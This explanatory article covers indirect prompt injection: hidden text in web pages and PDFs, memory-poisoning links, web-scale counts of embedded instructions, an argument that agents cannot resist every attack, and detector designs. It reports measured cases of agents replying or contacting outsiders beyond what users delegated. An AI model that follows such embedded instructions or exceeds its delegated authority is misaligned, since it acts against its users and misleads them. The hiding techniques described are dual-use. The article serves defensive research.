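# Embedded instructions in retrieved content: how they are flagged, reviewed and checked, and where the checks fail

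## How do instructions for an AI end up in the text it retrieves?

An embedded instruction is a passage in a web page, email or file meant to make an AI assistant do something its user did not ask for. Embedded instructions matter because assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions from text that strangers wrote. When a user asks for a summary of a page or a search through an inbox, the assistant's software fetches the material, and a large language model, a program that predicts text from patterns in a huge body of writing, produces the answer. *Retrieved content* is anything the assistant fetches that the user did not write. It includes web pages, emails, shared documents and the output of tools, which are other programs the assistant can call.

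Security researchers use the term *indirect prompt injection* for placing instructions in content that an assistant will read. (A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input.) Unlike a direct prompt injection, where the user types the manipulative text, an indirect one may be written by someone with no access to the assistant, and the user is usually the person harmed.

### One sequence of text

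A language model has a single input, a sequence of tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The assistant's software starts this sequence with the developer's standing instructions, for example on tone and available tools, and then adds the user's request. If the model calls a tool, such as one that opens a web page, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the sequence and passes the whole sequence to the model again. The model then either calls another tool or writes the answer that the user sees.

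In the format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, each message opens with a special marker and the name of a role, continues with the text, and closes with another marker. The five roles are *system* (basic settings such as the current date), *developer* (standing instructions), *user* (the person's request), *assistant* (the model's output) and *tool* (whatever a tool returned). When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks the roles in that order, from highest to lowest. A fetched web page therefore reaches the model labeled as tool output, which has the lowest rank.

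But the label is only more tokens in the same sequence, and the model learned its tendency to follow the ranking in training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the internal activity of four open models and found that it matched how a passage sounds more closely than the role on its label.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older weakness that engineers learned to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command in a form field on a website, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they make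 no inherent distinction between commands and data and only predict the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text ordering the model to approve the CV, and if the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and that designers should focus on limiting what a misdirected assistant can do.

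Companies that run assistants hold a similar view. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the threat keeps changing as assistants gain more data sources and autonomy, and that engineers cannot solve it permanently.

### The first full account

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and gave the first full account of it. Earlier work on manipulative prompts had assumed that the attacker was the user. The team argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so an application that processes a stranger's text is doing something close to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated the problem on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on their own test applications. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever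 page the user had open, and text on the page that was invisible to the user could change what the model did.

The same paper sorts the ways an embedded instruction can reach an assistant. The instruction's author can put it on a public page for a search to find, and may try to raise the page's search ranking. The author can also send it, for instance in an email that an assistant will process, or trick users into copying it from a website and pasting it into a chat. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw instructions inside images, for models that can read pictures.

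Greshake and colleagues list possible harms ranging from data theft and fraud to the spread of malware. The harm closest to everyday use is what they call manipulated content. Because the model stands between people and the information they want, an embedded instruction can lead it to summarise a document wrongly, leave out certain sources or insert undisclosed advertising. They expected the risk to grow where the answer is hard to verify, as with a very long document or one in a foreign language.

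### A page about accounting programs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that compares three accounting programs, A, B and C. The page looks like an ordinary review, with prices and lists of features. But its author has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to name B first and to cite the page as an authoritative source. The author has also added, in plain view, a false claim that the national auditor rated B the safest of the three.

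The white line is an example of *hidden text*, which a program can read but a person viewing the page normally cannot see. A web page arrives as HTML, a file that contains the words and code for their structure, while separate styling rules set colour, size and position. A browser applies the styling rules, but many assistants get the words from a text extractor, which converts the page to plain text and generally ignores the styling rules. Hidden text can therefore reach the assistant along with the visible text.

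*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test using a fake council web page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden from visitors and one in a visible note. Two of the hidden instructions never reached the model because one was in an HTML comment, a note in the code that browsers don't display, and the other was in an image's alternative text. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days. These were the visible note, white text on a white background, a block that the page's styling rules hid, and an element one pixel in size. Visitors saw a subscription price of £52, but the model received both that price and, a few lines later, an instruction to tell the user that the subscription was free.

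PDF files have the same gap between what a reader sees and what a program extracts. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two current assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was not visible on the page. Both assistants solved it correctly, even though their output showed that they had detected something odd about the document. The test was harmless, but an unseen author had added to the task in a way that the person who set it could not see on the page.

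In the accounting case, the model receives a single block of text in which the instruction to put B first appears among the prices and features, with no sign that it was written in white. If the model follows the instruction, the user gets a summary with B at the top and a citation that makes the page seem more authoritative than it is. The sentence about the auditor contains no instruction, so a model that ignores every embedded instruction on the page can still mislead the user by repeating the false rating. Summaries mostly repeat what a page states.

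### How much of it is on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (April 2026) reported the first web-scale count of embedded instructions. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of embedded instructions, most of them variations on an order to disregard earlier instructions. They also used Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines and so find servers that no web page links to.

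The search found 31,206 matches, and the team confirmed 15,387 of them in a partly manual check. The rest were in harmless places, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

The 15,387 instances come from all three sources combined. They don't give a rate for the whole web, because the team collected Censys and Shodan pages only if they already matched a phrase. Common Crawl alone yielded 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one URL in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The rate was lower on the most popular sites. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an embedded instruction then.

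Most of the instances were copied. After the team grouped texts that differed by only a few words, 363 templates remained, and 54 of these made up 95% of all instances. The most common template, an order to return random numbers, occurred 3,504 times. 144 templates occurred only once.

Site operators had placed 81% of the embedded instructions in the Common Crawl material on their own sites, so most did not come from intruders. Another 18% were in content that outside contributors supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in visitors' comments.

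About 70% of the confirmed instances were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. More than half of the total, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, short lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Another 1,996 were in structured data, which site owners supply mainly for search engines, 675 were in code comments, and 221 were in page metadata such as the descriptions used in link previews. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the team loaded the pages in January 2026, only 236 of these were visible. Styling hid 2,703, and most of the rest were no longer on the page.

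Instructions hidden from people may also be hidden from the assistant. Headers are not part of a page's text, so an assistant that works from extracted text never receives them, and the extractors that Saxton tried also dropped comments. The white line on the accounting page is a less common type, but it survives extraction, which also removes the signs that someone hid it. In a test of 13 models by Khodayari and colleagues, instructions succeeded most often on plain text, but even there the highest success rate was 8%, for small models.

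### What the authors want

The team also grouped the instances by aim. One text can have more than one aim, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | What the text typically asks for | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Disruption | Nonsense, random numbers or endless output in place of an answer | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | No reuse of personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
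| Bot detection | A set word in the reply, or some other act that gives a machine away | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | A different task, with no evident purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promotion | Praise, a citation, a positive review or a preference for one job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Disclosure of the developer's instructions or of secrets | 13 | 10 |

Many of these instructions come from website owners who do not want programs to copy their content. An owner can tell the program to stop, try to expose it, or give it an order that spoils its output. Few of the instructions attempt theft, although theft dominates security researchers' discussion of the subject.

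The accounting page falls under promotion. In that row, 1,040 instances promote a product or some content, on only 35 hosts. Another 542 are demands for a citation, from just two hosts. Nearly all of these come from one template on a single site, which tells the model to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic, distrust all others and give the page prominence. The second half of the accounting page's hidden line therefore has a close counterpart on the real web, but the figure of 542 is weak evidence of how many operators do this, because it reflects one operator's decision.

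All of these counts are lower bounds, because a keyword search finds only wordings that someone thought to look for. Khodayari and colleagues say this of their own result and list what their method can miss: new or disguised phrasing, languages other than English, text inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that serve the instruction only to AI visitors. The accounting page would not be in the table if its hidden line had been worded as friendly advice and contained none of the 3,963 phrases. The team also found that 99% of the instances were attempts to replace the assistant's current task outright, but that is probably partly because they searched for phrases of that type.

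### Growth, and a variant that uses links

*AI threats in the wild*, published by Google's security researchers in the same month, gives evidence of a trend. They too searched Common Crawl for familiar phrases, then used Google's model Gemini to sort the matches by intent and had people review the results. They found pranks, such as orders to change the assistant's tone, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. Some site owners meant to help, and asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries. A small number of texts were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these were crude and looked like experiments. The researchers repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found a relative rise of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or thousands.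 The scan also left out most social media, which Common Crawl does not cover.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), the security company Forcepoint published its own findings that week. Neither company saw evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

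In February, Microsoft (2026) described the clearest case of organised tooling, under the name *AI Recommendation Poisoning*. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. This works because most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. Many assistants can remember facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. If the assistant saves this instruction to memory, it can influence the answer to an unrelated question weeks later.

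Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made code whose promoters pitch it as a way for websites to build a presence in AI memory. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

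Unlike the hidden line on the accounting page, the prompt in one of these links arrives as if the user had typed it, so it counts as a user's request in a ranking like OpenAI's. Software that inspects only retrieved content will miss it. If the maker of program B put such a button on the comparison page, they would no longer need the white line.

How much harm an instruction can do depends on what the assistant can do. Forcepoint's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, rate a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. They had found a page that laid out a complete PayPal transaction for an agent with payment functions. In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had similarly found sites with hidden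 text meant to steer AI agents into cryptocurrency payments. The low-risk rating for summaries is fair if the concern is a company's computers, but a user who buys program B because of an invented safety rating may still be harmed.

### Three basic measures

Research on defences against embedded instructions uses a few standard measures. The *detection rate* is the share of embedded instructions that a detector or human reviewer flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the detector or reviewer flags. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the assistant follows the embedded instruction.

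Khodayari and colleagues' keyword search of Common Crawl covered 1.2 billion addresses and flagged 20,350 pages. Of the flagged pages, 9,676 held a confirmed instruction and 10,674 were false alarms. The false alarm rate was about nine in a million, but more than half of the flagged pages were harmless because pages with instructions are rare. A detector that flagged one harmless page in a hundred would have raised about 12 million false alarms on the same material. The search's detection rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many instructions it missed.

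## What makes a passage an instruction to the assistant rather than information for the reader?

Calculating a detection rate or a false alarm rate requires first deciding which passages count as embedded instructions. Grammar is a simple but imperfect test. It separates the hidden line on the accounting page, which is an imperative (a sentence that gives an order), from the statements about prices and features around it. But many imperatives in retrieved content are harmless, and statements can also steer an assistant.

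### Why grammar does not settle it

Recipes, installation guides and meeting notes are full of imperatives. A *benign instruction* is an imperative in retrieved content that the writer meant for a human reader, or that the assistant needs for the user's task. An assistant that summarises a recipe has to report its steps, and one that installs a program has to follow the guide's steps.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) shows why a filter needs to see the user's request. DataFilter is a language model that deletes embedded instructions from retrieved content before the assistant reads it. Its developers trained one version without showing it the user's request, then tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, office, chat and travel tasks. The attack success rate was 0%, but only because this version discarded every sentence that looked like an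 instruction, which would include the steps in a recipe.

People also make requests without imperatives. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) applies speech-act theory, the study of what people do by saying things, to the text users type into AI systems. In one of its examples, remarking that the music is too loud can be a request to turn it down. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) uses a scale of directness that runs from "Open the window" to "The air feels stuffy". The second sentence doesn't mention opening a window, so a listener needs to know the situation to recognise it as a request. The false claim about the auditor on the accounting page is even less like an order because it requests nothing, but it still gives a model a reason to put program B first.

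Whether a sentence is an instruction to the assistant can also depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent, an assistant that can take actions such as sending email, reading a document that contains an order to send a completed report to an address. The order is part of the content to summarise if the user asks for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A test based only on the sentence must get one of these cases wrong.

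### Three definitions

Khodayari and colleagues counted embedded instructions on the web. Their final criterion was whether a passage functions as an instruction to an automated model or agent, rather than as description, quotation or explanation. This excludes a tutorial that quotes an attack. The criterion does not depend on the user's request, because an archive of web pages has no user.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, define an injection as text in a tool's output that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. They add that a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, does not qualify even though it reads like an injection. Real tool outputs are full of such text, and the standard detectors they tested flagged most of it. *On Task, Off Track*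 (2026) starts from the similar principle that an instruction in untrusted content cannot redefine the user's request or authorise extra actions.

The third definition is a written list of rules. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the list to a language model that checks retrieved text for embedded instructions. Ten rules describe what counts, including text that takes control away from the user's task, requests extra work, makes an unrelated request or asks an unrelated question, calls special attention to particular information, sends the user to an outside source, or imitates a system message. For agents that use tools, the list adds exemptions. Instructions that the user's task needs are benign, and so is any content from a source that the user named. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions in that email do not count. A last exemption, which the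 team used on only one set of tests, is that the mere presence of someone's private data is not an injection.

### Six passages

The table applies the three definitions to six passages. The user has asked only for a summary in every row except the second, where the user has asked the agent to follow the guide. Some verdicts come from the researchers, such as those on the laptop (second verdict column) and "do not train" (first verdict column). The rest follow from the wording of the definitions, and some readers would judge the closer cases differently.

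| Passage | Functions as an instruction to an AI system | Asks for something other than the user's request | AgentWatcher's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring your laptop on Thursday" | No | No | Unclear |
| A setup command in a software guide | Only if the guide addresses agents | No | No, if the task needs it |
| "Do not train on this text" | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An email stating that the assistant is pre-authorised to reply | If an implied request counts | If an implied request counts | Yes if the assistant replies, unless an exemption applies |
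| "This page is the authoritative source" | If an implied request counts | If an implied request counts | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| The false claim about the auditor | No | No | No |

It is unclear whether AgentWatcher's rules cover the laptop example, because one rule covers any request unrelated to the user's task without specifying that the request must be addressed to an AI. Read literally, that rule would flag many ordinary reminders in an inbox.

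The setup command shows why the user's request matters, but the user's approval of a guide does not make every step in it safe. In one real attack that Chang and colleagues examine, a PDF that the user had asked Claude to follow contained a destructive command among its setup steps. AgentWatcher exempts only the steps that the task needs, so someone or something still has to judge which those are.

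The definitions classify "Do not train on this text" differently because it addresses AI systems but does not interfere with a summary. In the web count, all but 12 of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues put under data protection also tried to replace the assistant's current task, so nearly all of them would count under Kale and Vishwanath's definition as well.

The email and the "authoritative source" line are statements that imply requests, the first to reply to the message and the second to trust the page. In the web count, that line nearly always came with an explicit order to disregard earlier instructions, so the reviewers seldom had to judge it alone.

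None of the three definitions covers the claim about the auditor, so a detector that applied any of them perfectly would let it through. Wang and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write alternative rules, one of which covers misleading context aimed at framing the response in an unintended way. The claim might fall under that rule, but a detector could apply the rule only if it had evidence that the rating was false.

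AgentWatcher's exemption for named sources can be too broad. If a user asks a tool-using agent to summarize the accounting page, that page is the named source, so the exemption, read literally, covers everything on it, including the white line. AgentWatcher's rules for tasks without tools have no exemptions, so the same line would count there.

Wang and colleagues report the opposite error. A user had asked an agent to buy a set of pencils, and one of the user's emails was from Alice, who wanted a replacement light bulb and supplied the login for an account to pay with. AgentWatcher flagged the email because it requested an unrelated purchase with someone else's credentials, but the email was harmless in the test. Wang and colleagues concede that such cases can be inherently hard to decide without knowing how far to trust the source.

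### Features that make an instruction hard to recognise

Chang and colleagues describe embedded instructions along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They chose dimensions that change what a defence has to observe or where it has to intervene.

Three of the dimensions make sense only in relation to the user's task: whether the instruction is on the same topic, whether it changes the content of the answer without adding an action, and whether it lets the assistant complete the task while causing an extra effect. If the user wants a summary of a $500 invoice, an instruction to pay the invoice adds an action that software can block, but an instruction to report the total as $50 changes only what the summary says. The white line on the accounting page is also on topic and changes only the content of the answer.

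Another three features depend on the system. The instruction may be hidden from the user's view, it may come from a source the system trusts, or it may be meant to make a lasting change to the assistant's memory. The last three concern the text itself. A reader may have to decode or translate it, it may take effect only under a stated condition, or its author may have split it across several documents, each harmless alone. One documented attack on Microsoft's Copilot combined several of these features. Copilot correctly summarised an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein, and saved a malicious instruction to its memory only after the user had answered a follow-up question.

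These categories are not ranked by difficulty. A person looking at the page won't see an instruction in an HTML comment, but a detector that reads the full code can find it. Drawing the boundaries between categories also takes judgement. Chang and colleagues treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but note that a travel agent's provider might draw the line elsewhere.

A small experiment suggests that the features matter in combination. Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office tasks, all of which had failed against the model GPT-5.6-Luna, and had another model rewrite each one to be conditional, on topic and aimed only at content. With no added defence, seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. The team had chosen Luna partly because it resisted all the original attacks, so the initial 0% success rate does not show how safe models are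 in general.

### Judging the request by its context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) that looking for instructions inside data is the wrong approach for agents that act on a user's behalf. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that handles refunds has to act on approvals that arrive by email, so what matters is whether the head of department really approved this one.

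Their alternative comes from *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to the theory, it is appropriate to pass on information when doing so fits the norms of the setting. A doctor may send a patient's test result to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from passing on information to taking any action, and describe each request by five parameters:

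- The *sender* is whoever wrote or originated the request.
- The *receiver* is whoever gets the result of the agent's action, such as the recipient of a reply.
- The *subject* is the person whose data or interests are at stake, who may be neither the user nor the sender.
- The *information type* is the action or transfer of data that the request would bring about.
- The *transmission principle* is the authority for the action, which for an assistant means what the user has delegated to it.

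Once an agent has identified all five, it must still judge whether the action is legitimate, for instance whether it serves the user and protects the other people it affects.

Under this framework, the setup command is acceptable because the user delegated the installation. The pre-authorised email is not acceptable if the user asked only for a summary, since a sender cannot grant permission on the user's behalf. "Do not train on this text" is harder to judge because the site owner has a real interest in the text, but people disagree about how far an owner's wishes should bind an AI system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list such contested norms as an open problem. The auditor sentence is unacceptable because it names the auditor as the origin of a rating that the page's author invented, but an assistant would have to look beyond the page to find that out.

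To test how models handle authority, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One email said that the assistant already had permission to reply, for example under a company policy. The other said only that an automated reply would be fine. The user asked the assistant either to summarize the email or to send replies. A correct assistant would reply only when the user asked for replies, whichever clause the email contained.

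Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied in over 97% of cases when the user had authorised a reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of those that did not. SecAlign, a version of the model with extra training against embedded instructions, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim added only three or four percentage points. Most of the errors came from misjudging what the user had delegated, and would have happened without an attacker. Detectors that read only the email could barely tell the two versions of the email apart.

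One message can also contain both a request the user has authorised and one the user has not, so a single verdict on the whole message would be wrong for one of them. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do an authorised internal task and to send an unauthorised message to an outside contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the outsider in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, Claude and GPT-5.4 never contacted the outsider, and GPT-5.2 did so in 12% of cases.

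### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not think their framework solves the problem. They argue informally, from four premises, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this type without also blocking some legitimate requests.

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends partly on facts outside the text, such as whether the head of department approved the refund.
2. For any of the five parameters, an attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true.
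3. Each way of checking claims covers only some of them, so an agent will sometimes have to decide on a claim that it cannot check.
4. An agent that has the same information in two situations will behave in the same way in both.

When an agent cannot tell real approvals from invented ones, any rule that blocks every false claim of authority will also block some true ones. For example, if one email reports a real refund approval and another reports an invented one, the agent will block a legitimate refund if it refuses both and pay a fraudster if it accepts both.

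The second premise has experimental support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly all of the original emails, sending an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of a sample of 150 scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tested it against an *adaptive attacker*, which knows the defence and revises its text until it passes. The attacker, another language model, had up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs per scenario, and it succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

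An attacker can also leave the five parameters alone and try to influence what the agent judges to be legitimate. An email might add that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A quick confirmation serves the user if this is true, but an attacker can invent the claim to get the agent to confirm.

An appendix to the paper gives the argument as a short proof. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. The agent errs with probability *p* in the attack, where it should refuse, and with probability 1 − *p* in the legitimate case, where it should act. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An agent that approved one in ten refunds of this kind would pay 10% of the fraudulent ones and refuse 90% of the genuine ones.

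The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only where two such indistinguishable situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not show that every deployment has them. They predict that such situations will become more common as agents gain autonomy. The proof also gives both errors equal weight, but a designer can weight them differently. For example, a company might accept a few false approvals for small refunds but refuse every unverified request to delete a database.

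### Replies to the argument

Designers can do most about the third premise, because an agent can sometimes check a claim outside the text that contains it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention verifying a sender's identity cryptographically, asking the user and comparing the claim with external records. If the agent can learn from a trusted check which approval is real, the two situations no longer look the same and the proof does not apply. Likewise, an assistant could look for B's safety rating in the auditor's own publications.

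*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers some evidence that agents check claims when they can. In the study's tasks, a claim was either true or contradicted by a single item in the records. When the user stated a false claim, 27 of the agents went ahead with the task in under a third of runs. When the user left the claim out, they went ahead in about two thirds. Stating the claim seems to have given the agents something to verify. However, these claims came from the user, and the agents had access to the records that could refute them. Neither is true of a claim in a stranger's email about a conversation the agent never saw.

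Agents also judge requests better when they have a record of past exchanges with the sender. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle certain requests from a particular sender, and the sender then made a request outside that scope. With no earlier exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After up to ten legitimate requests from the same sender, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of the requests that were within scope, so they had not simply become more reluctant. But the improvement was large only for Claude, and these senders were not trying to deceive anyone. An attacker could use the early exchanges to give the agent a false picture of what the user allows.

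Finally, many tasks don't require the assistant to take instructions from what it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian grant that separating instructions from data is justified for simple uses. Summarising a web page is one such use, because the user wants to know what is on the page and the assistant can report that without following any instructions the page contains.

*ResumeShield* (2026) tested this approach on software that screens job applications, another task in which the document should not be a source of instructions. Embedded instructions manipulated the result in all 72 test cases without a defence, and in none when instructions and data were kept apart. The test used an idealised model of the screening system that assumed perfect separation, so it shows what perfect separation would achieve, but not how close a real language model can come to it. Even perfect separation would not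 remove the auditor's supposed rating from a summary of the accounting page, because that sentence is part of the data.

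## How do automated detectors flag embedded instructions?

Since no current assistant separates instructions from data perfectly, companies also screen what the assistant reads. A *detector* is software that checks whether retrieved content contains an embedded instruction. Most detectors examine an item before it reaches the assistant's model, but some run after the model proposes an action and look for the text that prompted it.

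The table lists seven families of detector, roughly from cheapest to most expensive to run.

| Family | What it reads | What it computes | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | The raw text | Whether any phrase on a list occurs | The matches and their positions |
| Comparison with the displayed page | The page's code and the page in a browser | Whether a visitor could see each passage | The hidden passages |
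| Small trained classifier | A few hundred words of text | A score learned from labelled examples | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Probe | A model's internal activity as it reads the text | A score learned from labelled examples | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Known-answer test | The text, after a trivial task | A model's attempt at the task | "Clean" if the right answer appears |
| Model with written rules | The text, the user's task and the agent's action | A short written judgement | Yes or no, and the suspect passage |
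| Behavioural test | The text | A model's reaction to the text | Whether the model tried to act |

### Phrase matching

Phrase matching is the only detection method that takes little enough computation to search the whole web. Khodayari and colleagues considered using machine-learning detectors to count embedded instructions across 1.2 billion pages, but rejected them because they would take too much computation.

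The researchers built their list of 3,963 phrases from a smaller set collected from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations. Many of the collected phrases followed a few patterns, such as an order to disregard instructions or take on a new role. The researchers listed alternative words for each part of a pattern and generated all the combinations. For example, a pattern with five verbs, four adjectives and three nouns yields 60 phrases.

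Searching a page 3,963 times, once for each phrase, would be slow, so the team used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the phrases at once. It arranges them in a tree, where phrases that begin with the same letters share a branch. The program reads the page one character at a time and follows the matching branch. If the next character doesn't fit, the program jumps to the longest partial match that is still possible, so it reads each page only once, however long the list is.

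For every match, the team's software recorded the phrase, its position in the server's response, the page element that contained it and a 1,000-character window of text around it. The software then grouped matches that were identical in all four, so that reviewers could judge copies of the same text together.

Developers can also write phrase filters for their own agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source screening system that Meta uses in production. Developers can respond quickly to a new wording by adding a scanner to the system, which they do by writing a regular expression, a pattern that matches many variants of a phrase.

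### Comparing the raw page with the displayed page

A second type of detector looks for hidden text, regardless of its wording. It has to work on the original page because plain text has no styling to inspect.

Browsers never display HTTP headers, code comments or metadata, so instructions there need no visibility test. For instructions elsewhere, Khodayari and colleagues opened each page in headless Chrome, a version of the browser that runs without a window. They waited 30 seconds for the page's scripts to finish, then found the suspect text and inspected the element around it. The table shows the signals they checked and how many embedded instructions each applied to.

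| How the text is hidden | What the software checks | Instances |
|---|---|---:|
| Colour close to the background | Contrast ratio below 4.5 | 2,397 |
| Another element covers it | Which element is in front at that position | 1,860 |
| It lies outside the visible window | The element's position relative to the window | 1,802 |
| Tiny letters | Font size of one pixel or less | 1,358 |
| Tiny element | Width or height of one pixel or less | 851 |
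| Display switched off | The display and visibility settings | 281 |
| Cut off or masked | The clipping settings | 108 |
| Placed behind other layers | A negative layer number | 29 |
| Fully transparent | Opacity of zero | 20 |
| Shifted far off the page | Large negative offsets | 20 |

The rows add up to more than the 2,703 instances hidden by styling because authors often combine methods. The most common combination was tiny text in a faint colour, placed underneath another element.

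The contrast ratio comes from web accessibility guidelines, which require at least 4.5 for ordinary text. The formula is (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05), where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Black text on white has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.05 = 21, the highest possible value.

On the accounting page from the running example, the hidden line is white text on a white background, so its contrast ratio is 1.05 / 1.05 = 1, the lowest possible value. The detector flags the line as hidden. It doesn't flag the prices, the features or the false claim about the auditor, because they are all visible.

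Hidden text is common on harmless pages. Designers use pale grey lettering with a contrast ratio below 4.5, drop-down menus stay hidden until someone opens them, and many sites include invisible descriptions for blind visitors' screen readers. A detector that blocked every page with hidden text would block much of the web. Khodayari and colleagues avoided this problem by testing visibility only for passages that reviewers had already confirmed as embedded instructions.

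A site can also send automated browsers a different page from the one that people see. In 1,583 cases, the instruction was missing when the team loaded the page. The owner may have removed it, or the site may have detected the automated browser. The team reloaded these pages in an ordinary browser window and checked them by hand.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. It can recognise wording that isn't on any list if it resembles the training examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced a well-known classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard. Meta built it by further training mDeBERTa, an existing model for analysing text, to recognise two types of attack: embedded instructions in third-party content, and attempts by users to override a model's safety rules. Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, the adjustable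 numbers that a model learns in training, while the models behind assistants have billions.

Meta has since replaced it with Prompt Guard 2. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta trained the 86-million-parameter version on attacks in English and other languages. The 22-million-parameter version is meant for English text and limited hardware, and stops slightly fewer attacks.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, set out the arithmetic behind this type of classifier. The model turns the text into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. It takes the first vector, which in models of this type summarises the whole text, and multiplies it by learned weights to get two numbers, *z*₀ for "clean" and *z*₁ for "injected". The larger number decides the verdict. A standard formula also converts the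 pair into a score between 0 and 1:

score = *e*^*z*₁ / (*e*^*z*₀ + *e*^*z*₁)

If *z*₀ is 1 and *z*₁ is 3, the score is 0.88. In examples from Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation, a simple greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. The developer chooses a threshold, and the software flags every tool response that scores above it.

Prompt Guard processes at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 380 English words, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. An accounting page of 3,000 tokens would need six segments, and each additional segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless segment had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless six-segment page would have a nearly 6% chance of at least one.

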